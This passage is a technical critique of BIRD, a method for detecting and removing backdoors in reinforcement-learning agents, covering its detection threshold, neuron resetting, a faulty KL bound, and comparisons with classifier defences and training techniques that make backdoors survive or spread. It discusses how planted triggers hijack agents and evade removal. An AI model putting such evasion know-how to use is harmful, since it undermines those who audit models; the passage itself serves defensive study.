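It is also unclear what $\eta_{\max}$ should be in You Shall Not Pass. In Chen and colleagues' backdoored policies, the true trigger lowers the win rate from 52.8% to 16.5%. If $\eta_{\max}$ is 100 percentage points, $\phi$ is −0.36. Even if the trigger made these policies lose every game, $\phi$ would be −0.53, so the test could never flag them.

Counting rewards instead of wins doesn't help. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), the paper that describes these games, a runner gets +1,000 for reaching the goal and −1,000 for failing. A fall of 36.3 points in the win rate therefore lowers the average reward by 726, and dividing by the range of 2,000 again gives −0.36. The same holds for the other two games, where a tie gives both players −1,000, just as a loss does. The difficulty is that the opponents are fairly equal, so even a good policy wins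 only about half the time, and its average reward can fall by only about half the range.

Yet an F1 of 0.667 means BIRD flagged at least four policies in this game. To flag a policy with the average win rate, BIRD would need a divisor of at most 59 percentage points (52.8/0.9), unless Chen and colleagues used a different threshold here. The main text of their paper does not give $\eta_{\max}$ for any game.

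The choice also matters in Atari. Yu and colleagues trained Breakout policies that averaged 445 points, so scores in the game can differ by at least that much. The scores of Chen and colleagues' Breakout policies fell from 298 to 8, a 97% loss. Dividing that fall by 445 gives −0.65, so BIRD would miss the backdoor.

The most lenient natural choice of divisor is the policy's average performance without the trigger, which makes $\phi$ the share of that performance the policy loses. The table divides the damage done by the true trigger by this average, using measurements from Chen and colleagues and from Yu and colleagues, who later repeated most of the same attacks. Atari results are in points, and the rest are win rates.

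| Scenario | Chen and colleagues | $\phi$ | Yu and colleagues | $\phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298 → 8.0 | −0.97 | 445.3 → 33.1 | −0.93 |
| Space Invaders | 610 → 19 | −0.97 | 722.2 → 114.1 | −0.84 |
| Qbert | 13,488 → 150 | −0.99 | – | – |
| Seaquest | 1,719 → 146 | −0.92 | 1,662.8 → 141.2 | −0.92 |
| StarCraft, QMIX | 74.4% → 6.5% | −0.91 | 99.1% → 21.9% | −0.78 |
| StarCraft, COMA | 93.0% → 1.3% | −0.99 | 95.1% → 35.7% | −0.62 |
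| You Shall Not Pass | 52.8% → 16.5% | −0.69 | 48.7% → 18.3% | −0.62 |
| Sumo, humanoids | 28.9% → 11.2% | −0.61 | 33.0% → 15.9% | −0.52 |
| Run to Goal, ants | 49.7% → 22.5% | −0.55 | 49.9% → 18.8% | −0.62 |

With this divisor, all six of Chen and colleagues' perturbation triggers reach the −0.9 threshold, two of them barely, but none of the opponent-action triggers do. In Yu and colleagues' versions of the attacks, only Breakout and Seaquest reach it. The two sets of results may differ partly because of how often each team showed the trigger. But the threshold seems to suit the policies that Chen and colleagues trained, and equally real backdoors in the same games can fail to reach it.

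A restored trigger can harm an agent's performance more than the true one, which may be how BIRD caught any backdoored policies in You Shall Not Pass. BackdooRL's trigger is a short sequence of moves at the start of a game, whereas the test applies the restored trigger at every step and can adapt it to each state. But such constant disturbance could also knock over a humanoid with no backdoor, which would explain the false alarms in the same game.

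### Policies that play badly to begin with

Chen and colleagues assume that every policy, clean or backdoored, performs near-optimally in the clean environment. A trigger can't reduce a weaker policy's return by as much. If the maximum difference is 300 and the lowest possible return is 0, a policy that averages 150 can lose at most 150, so its score can't fall below −0.5. Chen and colleagues advise a more conservative threshold for weaker policies, which here must mean one closer to zero.

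Moving the threshold from −0.9 closer to zero catches more backdoors, but it keeps every existing false alarm and may add new ones. Chen and colleagues report that BIRD is insensitive to the exact threshold. That is plausible for a game like Space Invaders, where their backdoored policies lose nearly all of their score and a clean policy should lose little, so many thresholds would separate the two. It is much less plausible for the two-player games, where the true trigger reduces the victim's wins by only about half to two thirds.

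A defender could instead set the threshold from the agent's own results. Guo and colleagues do something similar for the ant-shaped agents in their tests. They record the agent's total rewards while any backdoor is inactive and set the threshold at a value that would be an extreme outlier among them. To define an outlier, they use a median-based score like the one in Neural Cleanse, with a cut-off of 4 instead of 2. An agent that wins half its games is then compared with its own usual results, so the test can flag it before it loses 90% of what the game allows.

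## How does resetting neurons and retraining remove the backdoor?

Once BIRD has flagged a policy, it sets a few neurons to zero and then retrains the agent. The reset is meant to break a path through the network that the restored and true triggers probably both use. Chen and colleagues first tried retraining without the reset, letting agents play with the restored trigger on screen and giving them only the actual reward so that they would learn that the poisoned action loses points. The agents got better at playing with the restored trigger but still failed when the true trigger appeared.

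### Why retraining on the restored trigger is not enough

A made-up example shows how an agent can unlearn the restored trigger but keep the backdoor. A policy network scores each action and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the ball is on the right, and the network gives moving right a score of 3 and moving left a score of 1. If these are the only two actions, the agent moves right 88% of the time.

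The attacker's training has created a neuron that responds to the true trigger and adds 6 to the score for left. The score for left is now 7 against 3, and the agent moves left 98% of the time. The restored trigger covers slightly different pixels, so it activates the same neuron less strongly, and the neuron adds 4.5. The agent then moves left 92% of the time.

Retraining with the restored trigger has to lower the score for left. It could weaken the neuron that the attacker created, which would stop both triggers from working. But it could instead make another neuron respond only to the pixels of the restored trigger and subtract 5 from the score for left. The agent would then play well with the restored trigger on screen, because the scores would be 0.5 and 3. The true trigger wouldn't activate the new neuron, so its scores would still be 7 and 3. Retraining on the actual reward can't favour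 the better repair, because the true trigger never appears during retraining.

Chen and colleagues tried varying the restored trigger during retraining, for instance by adding random noise. The agents unlearned the true trigger only when the restored one was already very similar to it. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review of the field, describes the same problem in image classifiers, where retraining on an inexact reconstruction removes less of the backdoor. One method in the review did better by generating many different patterns that all worked as triggers and retraining on the whole set. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, this cut the attack's success rate to 9.1% in the worst case. Adding random noise to one pattern is probably less effective, because the noisy versions may all act on the same part of the backdoor.

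Retraining also often made Chen and colleagues' agents play worse when the trigger was absent. An agent uses the same weights with and without the trigger, so a change that improves its play on frames with the trigger can worsen its play on frames without it.

Yuan and Guo measured how much damage a badly restored trigger can do by retraining agents on triggers that Neural Cleanse had reconstructed poorly. In Breakout, where they cut games off after 2,000 steps, the average score with the true trigger present fell from 16.4 to 11.5, and the score in the clean game fell from 22.3 to 12.7. In Space Invaders, the score under the trigger improved from 108 to 294, but the clean score fell from 685 to 302. Their retraining included a constraint to protect normal play. However, because they had no clean environment, they used the restored trigger to decide which frames were clean, so a wrong trigger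 could also make the constraint apply to the wrong frames. BIRD avoids this particular problem because its defender has a clean environment.

Training on clean frames alone avoids the bad reconstruction but leaves the backdoor mostly intact. *Fine-Pruning* (2018), an early defence for image classifiers, explains that clean inputs do not activate the neurons that carry the backdoor, so the gradients for those neurons are close to zero and training barely changes their weights.

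### A path that both triggers share

Earlier researchers treated planting a backdoor in a neural network as building one or a few *shortcuts* from the trigger to the attacker's chosen output, which in an agent is the poisoned action. The restored trigger causes similar poisoned actions to the original, so Chen and colleagues guessed that it works at least partly through the same shortcut, even if the two triggers look different. Breaking the shared part would then disable both. In the made-up example, zeroing the neuron that the attacker created leaves the scores at 1 and 3 under either trigger, so the agent correctly moves right.

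To test the idea, they recorded which neurons each trigger activated most strongly and compared the two lists. They plot the percentage of neurons common to both lists in a bar chart and describe the overlap as large. Only a researcher who knows the true trigger can make this comparison, so a defender has to assume the overlap exists.

The comparison is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both lists come from frames of the same game. Neurons that respond to the ball or the paddle may be highly active under the true trigger, under the restored trigger and with no trigger, so two lists from ordinary frames might also overlap heavily. A large overlap does rule out chance, since if a layer has 512 neurons, two random lists of 20 would share fewer than one neuron on average. But the chart compares only the two triggers, and a better test would leave out neurons that are just as active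 on clean frames.

An agent still sees the rest of the screen when a trigger appears, so Chen and colleagues can't be quite right that the trigger activates only the neurons on the shortcut. This matters when BIRD selects neurons to reset.

The restored trigger has to be good enough to activate the shortcut, however large the overlap is. When Chen and colleagues ran their removal procedure with triggers reconstructed by Neural Cleanse and Pixel, it worked less well than with BIRD's own triggers.

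### Choosing the neurons and resetting them

The removal procedure has four steps:

1. Add the restored trigger to the input of the backdoored policy and record the activation of every neuron.
2. Rank the neurons by activation and select the top $L$, where $L$ is between 10 and 30.
3. Set the weights of the selected neurons to zero.
4. Retrain the policy with PPO under the actual reward, adding the restored trigger periodically. Keep some frames clean, and on those limit how far the new policy can move from the old one.

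The last step retrains the whole network. Chen and colleagues wanted the agent to have enough capacity to learn to play while the trigger is visible, and a few reset neurons might not provide it.

BIRD resets the neurons that are most active under the restored trigger, whether or not they have much influence on the agent's action. The paper describes the procedure as erasing the "most vulnerable" shortcuts, but BIRD does not select neurons by how sensitive the action is to them, which a defender would measure with gradients.

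Suppose one neuron tracks the ball, and its activation is 5.0 on a clean frame and 5.1 when the restored trigger is present. Another neuron is part of the shortcut, and the trigger raises its activation from 0.1 to 3.0. BIRD ranks the ball-tracking neuron higher, although the trigger barely affects it. Ranking by the change in activation would put the shortcut neuron first, because its activation rises by 2.9 and the ball-tracking neuron's rises by only 0.1.

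*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) reviews several other rules for identifying suspect neurons, used in defences for image classifiers. *Fine-Pruning* flags neurons that are inactive on clean data, and Adversarial Neuron Pruning flags those that are sensitive to adversarial noise. Another measure, the trigger-activated change, is the difference in a neuron's activation between clean and poisoned inputs. A defender normally has no poisoned inputs to compute it from, but a defender using BIRD has both the restored trigger and a clean game, and could estimate it with little extra computation.

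Because BIRD ranks neurons by activation, it probably resets some that the agent needs. This is a particular risk in the layers that process images, where a single set of weights scans the whole screen for one feature. Weights that respond to small bright squares might detect both TrojDRL's patch and the ball in Breakout. Setting them to zero would remove both responses, and retraining would have to rebuild the response to the ball.

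Resetting too few neurons may leave the shortcut working, while resetting too many may do lasting damage to normal play. Chen and colleagues choose $L$, the number of neurons to reset, separately for each policy by watching its performance in the first few iterations of retraining, and report that small changes in $L$ make little difference. They also tried an attack designed to prevent high activations in the network.

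In real use, though, a defender can watch the agent only in the clean game and with the restored trigger. An agent can do well in both and still obey the true trigger, as the made-up example showed. A defender can therefore tell from early results that $L$ is too large, but not that it is large enough, and the same is true after retraining. Running BIRD's search again with the original value network would probably return much the same trigger, which the agent has by then unlearned.

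### What happens to a neuron set to zero

A typical neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and applies an *activation function* to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The neuron then passes its output to the next layer through its outgoing weights.

If BIRD sets a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias to zero, the neuron outputs zero for every input. The gradient for each outgoing weight is proportional to the neuron's output, which is zero. The gradients for the incoming weights depend on the slope of ReLU at zero, which standard software also treats as zero. Retraining therefore can't reactivate the neuron, and re-initialising it this way effectively deletes it.

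If BIRD instead sets only the outgoing weights to zero, the neuron still responds to its inputs, and retraining can reconnect it. This gives the agent more capacity to recover its normal play, but leaves the neuron's response to the trigger in the network. The main text of Chen and colleagues' paper does not specify which weights they set to zero. *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024), a defence for classifiers, gives suspect neurons random weights, drawn from a range that keeps activity at a similar level across layers, so the neurons can start learning again at once.

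### How much the reset adds

To measure the effect of the reset, Chen and colleagues retrained the five backdoored policies from each of three scenarios, once with the reset and once without. They used the restored trigger and the limit on drift in both cases, then tested the agents with the true trigger present.

| Scenario | No defence | Retraining without the reset | Retraining with the reset |
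|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, COMA | 1.3% | 6.7% | 90.7% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 16.5% | 29.5% | 46.7% |
| Qbert | 150 points | printed as 0.0% | 12,694 points |

The result is clearest for the COMA teams. They won 93.0% of clean games before any defence, so retraining has a mitigation rate of only 0.06 without the reset, compared with 0.97 with it. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean games had already brought the win rate under the trigger to 5.3%, so showing the team the restored trigger added almost nothing.

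In You Shall Not Pass, the mitigation rate is 0.36 without resetting neurons and 0.83 with it. Retraining with the restored trigger helped even without the reset, since fine-tuning on clean games reached a win rate of only 18.4%. Perhaps practice against a constant disturbance makes a humanoid steadier in general, including when its opponent shows the true trigger.

The Qbert figure without the reset is printed as "0.0%±0.0%", although the game is scored in points and the neighbouring figure is in points. If it means zero points, all five agents scored nothing, which is worse than the 150 points they averaged with no defence. Retraining would then have ruined the agents' performance, and the result would be weak evidence about whether they still had the backdoor. If it means that the agents recovered 0% of their lost performance, they would have stayed near 150 points. It could also be a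 misprint. On either of the first two readings, the reset helped greatly, but the figure can't be used to calculate how much.

These results show that resetting neurons can matter a great deal, but not that BIRD picks the right ones, because the comparison doesn't include resetting the same number of neurons at random. A random reset might also help, since disrupting the network could make the agent's choices less certain and let it discover better actions sooner. PPO learns from the actions that the agent tries, and an agent that takes the poisoned action on 99% of patched frames rarely tries anything else.

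However, that would mainly help the agent unlearn the restored trigger, which Chen and colleagues found plain retraining could already do. The difficulty was getting the unlearning to transfer to the true trigger, and a shared shortcut explains that transfer better. A random reset would be an easy way to check.

### Protecting normal play

Chen and colleagues want the retrained policy $\pi_\phi$ to score about as well in the clean game as the backdoored policy $\pi'$ did. The backdoored policy is a good standard for this, since it plays well without the trigger. Ideally, they would require

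$$|\eta(\pi_\phi) - \eta(\pi')| \le \epsilon_1$$

throughout retraining, where $\eta$ is the expected total reward in the clean environment.

They call this difference "intractable during training". A defender can estimate it by playing many clean games, as BIRD does when it tests for a backdoor, but repeating that after every update would be slow, and the estimate would be noisy. The KL divergence is much easier to use. The defender gives a clean frame to both policies and compares their action probabilities, without playing the game to the end. BIRD's final objective is therefore

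$$\max_\phi \; \eta(\pi_\phi, \Delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\phi(s) \,\|\, \pi'(s)) \le \epsilon_1,$$

where $\eta(\pi_\phi, \Delta)$ is the expected total reward with the restored trigger present.

Suppose the old policy moves right with probability 0.90 and left with probability 0.10 on a clean frame. With a limit of 0.01, the new policy could lower the probability of moving right to about 0.855. BIRD applies the limit only to clean frames, because on frames with the trigger the limit would keep the agent close to the behaviour that the defender wants to remove.

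The KL limit compares the agent with the original policy throughout retraining, while PPO's clipping only limits the size of each update. The reset may make the network play quite differently even on clean frames, and the KL limit also pulls it back towards its old behaviour on those frames.

The order of the two policies in the KL divergence also matters. BIRD puts the new policy first, so the divergence becomes very large if the agent starts taking an action that the old policy almost never chose. It increases much less if the agent drops an old action. For example, if the old policy moved left and right equally often and the new one always moves left, BIRD's divergence is only 0.69, while the reverse order gives infinity. BIRD's version therefore guards better against strange new behaviour than against the loss of an old skill.

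### Why the printed bound fails

Chen and colleagues justify the KL limit with the inequality

$$|\eta(\pi_\phi) - \eta(\pi')| \le C \max_{s \sim \rho^{\pi'}} \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\phi(s) \,\|\, \pi'(s)),$$

where $C$ is a constant and the maximum is over the clean states that the old policy visits. If this were true, making the KL divergence 100 times smaller would also make the largest possible change in reward 100 times smaller.

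A game with one decision is enough to show that it isn't true. One action pays 1 and the other pays 0. The old policy chooses the better action with probability 0.50 and the new policy with probability 0.51, so the expected reward changes by 0.01. The KL divergence is

$$0.51 \log\frac{0.51}{0.50} + 0.49 \log\frac{0.49}{0.50} \approx 0.0002.$$

The inequality then requires $C$ to be at least 50. Smaller changes to the policy require a larger constant:

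| Change in probability | Change in reward | KL divergence | Smallest $C$ that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000002 | 500 |

For a small change $\delta$ in the probability, the reward changes by $\delta$ but the KL divergence is only about $2\delta^2$. The required constant is therefore about $1/(2\delta)$, which grows without limit as $\delta$ shrinks, so no fixed $C$ can cover every case.

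Chen and colleagues put their derivation in a supplement. Any correct derivation would need a condition that excludes this simple game, but their paper states the inequality without one. Yuan and Guo's paper, which shares two authors with BIRD, presents the same inequality as a theorem, with the two policies in the opposite order. Its proof doesn't add such a condition either, and the error in the proof can be identified.

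The proof begins with a result from *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), the source of the term $C$ times the maximum KL divergence. That result doesn't compare the new policy's reward with the old policy's reward. It compares the new reward with an estimate: the old reward plus a correction for the changed action probabilities. The correction is

$$N = \sum_s \rho^{\pi}(s) \sum_a \hat\pi(a \mid s)\, A_\pi(s,a),$$

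where $\pi$ is the old policy, $\hat\pi$ is the new one, and $A_\pi$ is the advantage of each action under the old policy. A bound proportional to the KL divergence is correct for the error in this estimate.

In the one-decision game, the old policy earns 0.5 on average, so the better action has an advantage of +0.5 and the worse one −0.5. The correction is $0.51 \times 0.5 - 0.49 \times 0.5 = 0.01$. This is the entire change in reward, so the estimate is exact, but the correction is not small compared with the KL divergence.

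Yuan and Guo also have to bound $N$ to get from the estimate to the theorem. They write it in terms of the difference between the new and old action probabilities, then replace that difference with a constant times the KL divergence. This replacement is the mistake, since here the probabilities differ by 0.01 and the KL divergence is 0.0002. They cite *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) for the argument, but in that paper's guarantee for this kind of update, the worst-case loss grows with the square root of the KL limit.

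The printed inequality does hold in the special case where the old policy always takes the same action in a given state. If the new policy takes a different action with probability $\delta$, the KL divergence with the old policy first is $-\log(1-\delta)$, which is at least $\delta$. In BIRD's order the divergence is infinite, so the inequality holds but is useless. Policies trained with PPO usually keep some randomness, so this case doesn't justify the general bound.

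### What a square-root bound still guarantees

A correct bound for a single decision appears in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026), which applies it to uncertainty about how an environment behaves. The change in the expected value of any quantity is at most

$$(\text{largest value} - \text{smallest value}) \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}}.$$

This follows from *Pinsker's inequality*, which limits how far two probability distributions can differ when their KL divergence is small. In the one-decision game, the rewards differ by 1, so the bound is $\sqrt{0.0001} = 0.01$, which is almost exactly the actual change.

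The main idea behind BIRD's constraint still holds with the square root, since the possible loss of reward goes to zero as the KL divergence does. But the bound shrinks more slowly than the KL limit, so a limit 100 times tighter makes the bound only 10 times smaller.

Longer games need a weaker bound, since a small change in one decision can lead the agent into states where it makes further mistakes. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, studied how much reward an agent loses when it imitates another policy imperfectly. They proved that the loss is at most

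$$\frac{2\sqrt{2}\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon},$$

where rewards at each step lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, and $\epsilon$ limits the average KL divergence over the states that the original policy visits. They put the original policy first in the divergence, but Pinsker's inequality works in either order, so a bound of the same form applies to BIRD.

With typical settings, this bound is too loose to be useful in practice. If $\gamma = 0.99$, the total reward of any policy lies between $-100R_{\max}$ and $100R_{\max}$, so no two policies can differ by more than $200R_{\max}$. With a KL limit of 0.01, which Yuan and Guo use as their default, the bound on the loss is about $2{,}800R_{\max}$, 14 times the largest loss possible. The bound rules out some losses only if the limit is below 0.00005. To guarantee a loss of no more than 1% of the full range, the defender would need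 a limit of about five billionths, which would leave almost no freedom to retrain. A better proof can't help much in general, because Xu and colleagues constructed an example in which the loss grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$.

In most games, the clean score falls far less than in that worst case. After BIRD, the Qbert agents averaged 13,389 points in the clean game, compared with 13,488 before. A defender has to tune the KL limit, and Yuan and Guo's tests in Pong suggest that this needs some care. With limits of 0.005 and 0.01, their retrained agent averaged 0.734 in the clean game, but with a limit of 0.05 it averaged 0.333. The looser limit did not help against the trigger either, as the score with the trigger present was 0.728 at 0.01 and 0.714 at 0.05. A defender with a clean environment can check for this damage by playing some clean games after retraining, and can tighten the limit if the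 score has fallen.

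## Do backdoors sit in a few neurons, and can they return after a reset?

BIRD resets just 10 to 30 neurons, which can work only if the backdoor depends on a small part of the network. Experiments on agents and image classifiers mostly support that assumption. But experiments on classifiers show that a network can look clean after a repair and still relearn its backdoor from a few poisoned examples.

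### What a backdoor looks like inside an agent

An agent's training data and targets keep changing as it improves, and its network often gets worse at learning. Developers counter this with techniques that limit the size of weights, normalise the activity in each layer or reset idle neurons. In *Angel or Demon*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked whether seven such techniques help or hinder an attacker.

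They ran 14,664 experiments on nine control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a simulated robot run. They used four attacks, TrojDRL and the later BadRL, SleeperNets and UNIDOOR, with false sensor readings as triggers instead of patches of pixels. They tested each attack both during the agent's original training and afterwards, by retraining a finished agent. Two training stages, four attacks, 47 backdoors, three runs of each and eight settings (the seven techniques and none) give 2 × 4 × 47 × 3 × 8 = 9,024 experiments. The other 5,640 tested combinations of techniques.

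Ma and colleagues plotted the weights in one layer of the policy network to see where a backdoor sits. A few weights were much larger in the backdoored agent than in a normally trained one. They conclude that only a small number of weights carry the backdoor, and that these have little to do with the normal task.

The plot alone doesn't prove this, because large weights could be a side effect of the attack. A stronger test would be to set those weights to zero and check whether the trigger still worked. The networks were also small, with 64 neurons in each hidden layer, so 30 neurons would be nearly half a layer. A backdoor in a larger Atari network could be arranged differently.

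A second measurement supports the idea that the backdoor is separate from normal play. For each of 64 states, one of which contained the trigger, Ma and colleagues computed the gradient $g$, the direction in which that state pushes the weights during training. They compared each pair of states by

$$\frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_j\|},$$

which is 1 if two states push the weights the same way and 0 if the two directions are perpendicular. In the case they present as typical, the state with the trigger scored close to 0 against the ordinary states.

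This would explain why fine-tuning on clean games has so little effect on the backdoor. A small training step on an ordinary state changes the loss on the triggered state by about $-\eta\, g_{\text{ordinary}} \cdot g_{\text{trigger}}$, where $\eta$ is the step size. If the dot product is near zero, the agent can train on ordinary play for a long time without changing how it responds to the trigger.

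### Resetting neurons that seem to do nothing

Of the seven techniques, ReDo is the closest to BIRD's reset. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues designed it to recycle *dormant* neurons, which have become almost inactive (*The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). They found that the number of dormant neurons rises steadily as an Atari agent trains, and that deleting them doesn't affect its score. The main cause seems to be that the agent's learning targets keep changing. In an image classifier, the number of dormant neurons fell during training on fixed labels but rose when they kept shuffling the labels.

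ReDo gives each neuron $i$ in a layer of $H$ neurons the score

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k} \mathbb{E}\,|h_k(x)|},$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the neuron's activation on input $x$. The average neuron in a layer therefore scores 1. At regular intervals during training, ReDo resets every neuron that scores below a threshold, usually 0.1. It gives the neuron new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. Ma and colleagues used a version that resets the most dormant neurons in each layer.

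ReDo and BIRD seem to choose opposite neurons, since ReDo picks those that are quiet on ordinary inputs and BIRD those that are active under the restored trigger. But a neuron that responds only to the trigger fits both descriptions. Suppose its activation is 0.1 on clean frames and 3.0 on frames with the trigger, and the layer's average is 1.5. The attackers in Ma and colleagues' study poisoned at most 0.4% of the training data, so the neuron's average activation is

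$$0.996 \times 0.1 + 0.004 \times 3.0 \approx 0.11.$$

The neuron's score is about 0.07, and ReDo resets it. The neuron looks dormant only because the attacker poisons so few frames. BIRD would probably select it too, because it is highly active whenever the trigger appears.

The two methods differ in how they treat neurons used in normal play. For example, ReDo would not reset a neuron that tracks the ball, but BIRD may. ReDo would also miss a neuron used for both the backdoor and normal play. Ma and colleagues suggest that ReDo may disrupt backdoor neurons by accident, but they don't report how many of the neurons it reset were involved in a backdoor.

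ReDo had only a mild effect on the attacks. Ma and colleagues measured the *attack success rate*, the share of trigger appearances at which the agent takes the poisoned action. When the attacker retrained a finished agent, ReDo left the rate at 0.736 in the four classic control tasks. It lowered the rate from 0.234 to 0.213 in the two physics tasks and from 0.178 to 0.152 in the three robotic tasks. Normal performance in the robotic tasks fell much more, from 0.745 to 0.605 on a scale from 0 to 1. These rates are averages, and the effect varied widely between attacks. In the robotic tasks, UNIDOOR's success rate fell from 0.264 to 0.017, but TrojDRL's rose from 0.344 to 0.454.

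ReDo resets neurons while the attacker is still training the agent, so the agent sees more poisoned examples after every reset and can relearn the backdoor. These figures therefore don't measure how well a reset removes a backdoor. BIRD resets neurons after the attacker has finished, so ReDo's weak effect is not evidence against BIRD.

BIRD could still reset neurons the way ReDo does. Randomizing a neuron's incoming weights erases its response to the trigger, and setting its outgoing weights to zero cuts its link to the poisoned action. The neuron still activates, so retraining can put it back to use.

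### How defences for image classifiers choose neurons

Image classifiers provide better evidence that a few neurons can carry a backdoor, because researchers have deleted chosen neurons from them and then tested whether the true trigger still worked.

*Fine-pruning* applies almost the same rule as ReDo, but to a fully trained network. It deletes the neurons that are least active on clean images and then fine-tunes the rest. *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) tested it with 500 clean images against 12 attacks on CIFAR-10. The average attack success rate fell only from 96.3% to 56.5%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 93.5% to 85.8%. An attack that makes its backdoor features resemble those of clean images still succeeded 98% of the time. Low activity on clean images is evidently not a reliable sign of a backdoor neuron.

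Li and colleagues' own method, *reconstructive neuron pruning* (RNP), damages the network on purpose to reveal the backdoor. It uses the same 500 clean images, about 1% of the training set:

1. Train the network to get the clean images wrong until it does no better than guessing. This mostly damages the neurons that do the normal work. The network then tends to give the attacker's chosen answer for every image.
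2. Keep the damaged weights fixed, and give each *filter* (a set of weights that scans the image for one feature) a multiplier between 0 and 1. Adjust the multipliers so that the network gets as many of the same images right as possible.
3. Go back to the original network and delete the filters whose multipliers fell close to zero.

One simple explanation for the second step is that the backdoor filters now push every image towards the attacker's answer, so turning them down reduces the errors. Li and colleagues give a somewhat different explanation, arguing that the network reuses its backdoor neurons to replace the features it lost.

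RNP cut the average attack success rate to 5.0%, with accuracy at 92.2%. Against BadNets, a simple patch attack, deleting 41 neurons lowered the success rate from 100% to 0.2%. That is about 1% of the several thousand filters in the network, a ResNet-18. No attack required more than 155 deletions. These results are much stronger evidence that a backdoor sits in a few neurons than a plot of large weights, because the backdoor stopped working once the neurons were deleted and the network's normal accuracy barely changed.

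However, Li and colleagues report that RNP is less effective when the attacker poisons 1% of the training data or less, because the backdoor neurons are then harder to tell from clean ones. Attacks on agents, including TrojDRL, usually poison that little data, so RNP might do worse on agents than its results on classifiers suggest.

ULRL, the method in *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples*, also begins by making the network fail on clean images, again using 1% of the data. It then checks only the last layer, which has one neuron for each class, and flags neurons with unusually large weight changes. After restoring the original network, it gives the flagged neurons random weights and fine-tunes the whole network on the clean images. A penalty pushes the flagged neurons' new weights away from their old direction so that fine-tuning doesn't recreate the old weights.

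In one example, ULRL flagged two of the ten neurons, including the one for the attacker's chosen class. The attack success rate fell from 99.9% to 28.1% in the first three passes of retraining and to 0.5% by the eighth, so giving the two neurons random weights was not enough to remove the backdoor without retraining.

The last layer of an agent playing Breakout has one neuron for each action. If an attack always makes the agent move left, ULRL might flag the neuron for that action. TrojDRL's untargeted attack may leave no single neuron to flag.

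The ULRL experiments also included fine-pruning and RNP. The table compares these results with those from tests that Li and colleagues ran in 2023. Both used CIFAR-10 and 12 attacks, but the two sets of attacks differed.

| Method | Attack success, 2023 tests | Change in accuracy | Attack success, 2024 tests | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.3% | – | 98.2% | – |
| Fine-pruning | 56.5% | −7.8 points | 25.4% | +0.7 points |
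| RNP | 5.0% | −1.4 points | 6.6% | −9.6 points |
| ULRL | – | – | 1.2% | +0.7 points |

Each new method did best in its own developers' tests. RNP removed backdoors about as well in the second set of tests, but it reduced accuracy much more. Fine-pruning's results differ so much that its performance must depend heavily on the attacks and the settings.

A backdoor can also be simple but spread across many neurons. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. They measured how the attacker's training had changed the weights and split that change into *directions*, each a pattern of changes that can involve every neuron in a layer. They compared the five largest directions with those from clean training. Most were within 30 degrees of a clean direction, but one was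 more than 70 degrees away.

Removing that direction brought the attack success rate close to zero. The attack was also weak when that direction was kept and the rest of the change was discarded, so the backdoor relied on weights that the model used for its normal task. Fine-pruning and three other defences left at least 93% of the change along the backdoor's direction, measured by its squared size. Deleting individual neurons can therefore miss most of a backdoor that is spread thinly over a whole layer.

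Yang and colleagues' method needs the agent's weights from before the attack. The defender may be able to find them if the attacker retrained a public agent and uploaded it again, but not if the attacker trained the agent from scratch.

### Training that makes a backdoor harder to reset

A small backdoor is easy to break but may also be easy to rebuild. Weight clipping, which Ma and colleagues also tested, limits the size of weights, so it should directly shrink the backdoor's large weights. But when the attacker poisoned an agent's original training, clipping lowered the attack success rate only from 0.698 to 0.682 in the classic control tasks and from 0.595 to 0.536 in the robotic ones.

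Ma and colleagues think that the network quickly rebuilds the backdoor after each clipping, because a backdoor needs only a few weights, whereas normal play needs many weights working together. When the attacker retrained a finished agent, clipping reduced both attack success and normal performance more, by 17% on average and 20% respectively. They inferred the quick rebuilding from final scores, and the agent kept receiving poisoned examples throughout, so the results don't show that a backdoor would return in a clean environment.

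Other techniques spread the backdoor out. *Spectral normalisation* limits how strongly a layer can amplify its input. With it, the gradient of the triggered state lined up almost exactly with those of ordinary states, instead of being perpendicular to them. Weight decay and layer normalisation seem to work in a similar way. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, these techniques mostly weakened the attacks. But a backdoor that survived would share many weights with normal play, so resetting 30 neurons might miss much of it, and resetting more would damage the agent. Developers use these techniques for ordinary reasons, so a defender could meet such a backdoor even if the attacker never planned to spread it out.

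Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) was the only one of the seven techniques that clearly helped attackers. It looks for flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights make little difference. At each step, it moves the weights $w$ a short distance $\rho$ in the direction $g$ that raises the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \nabla L\!\left(w + \rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}\right).$$

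When the attacker retrained a finished agent, SAM raised the attack success rate in the robotic tasks from 0.178 to 0.326 and normal performance from 0.745 to 0.814. A single attack accounted for about three quarters of the rise in attack success. In the physics tasks, the attack success rate rose from 0.234 to 0.295, but in the classic control tasks it fell from 0.736 to 0.684. SAM made almost no difference when the attacker poisoned the original training.

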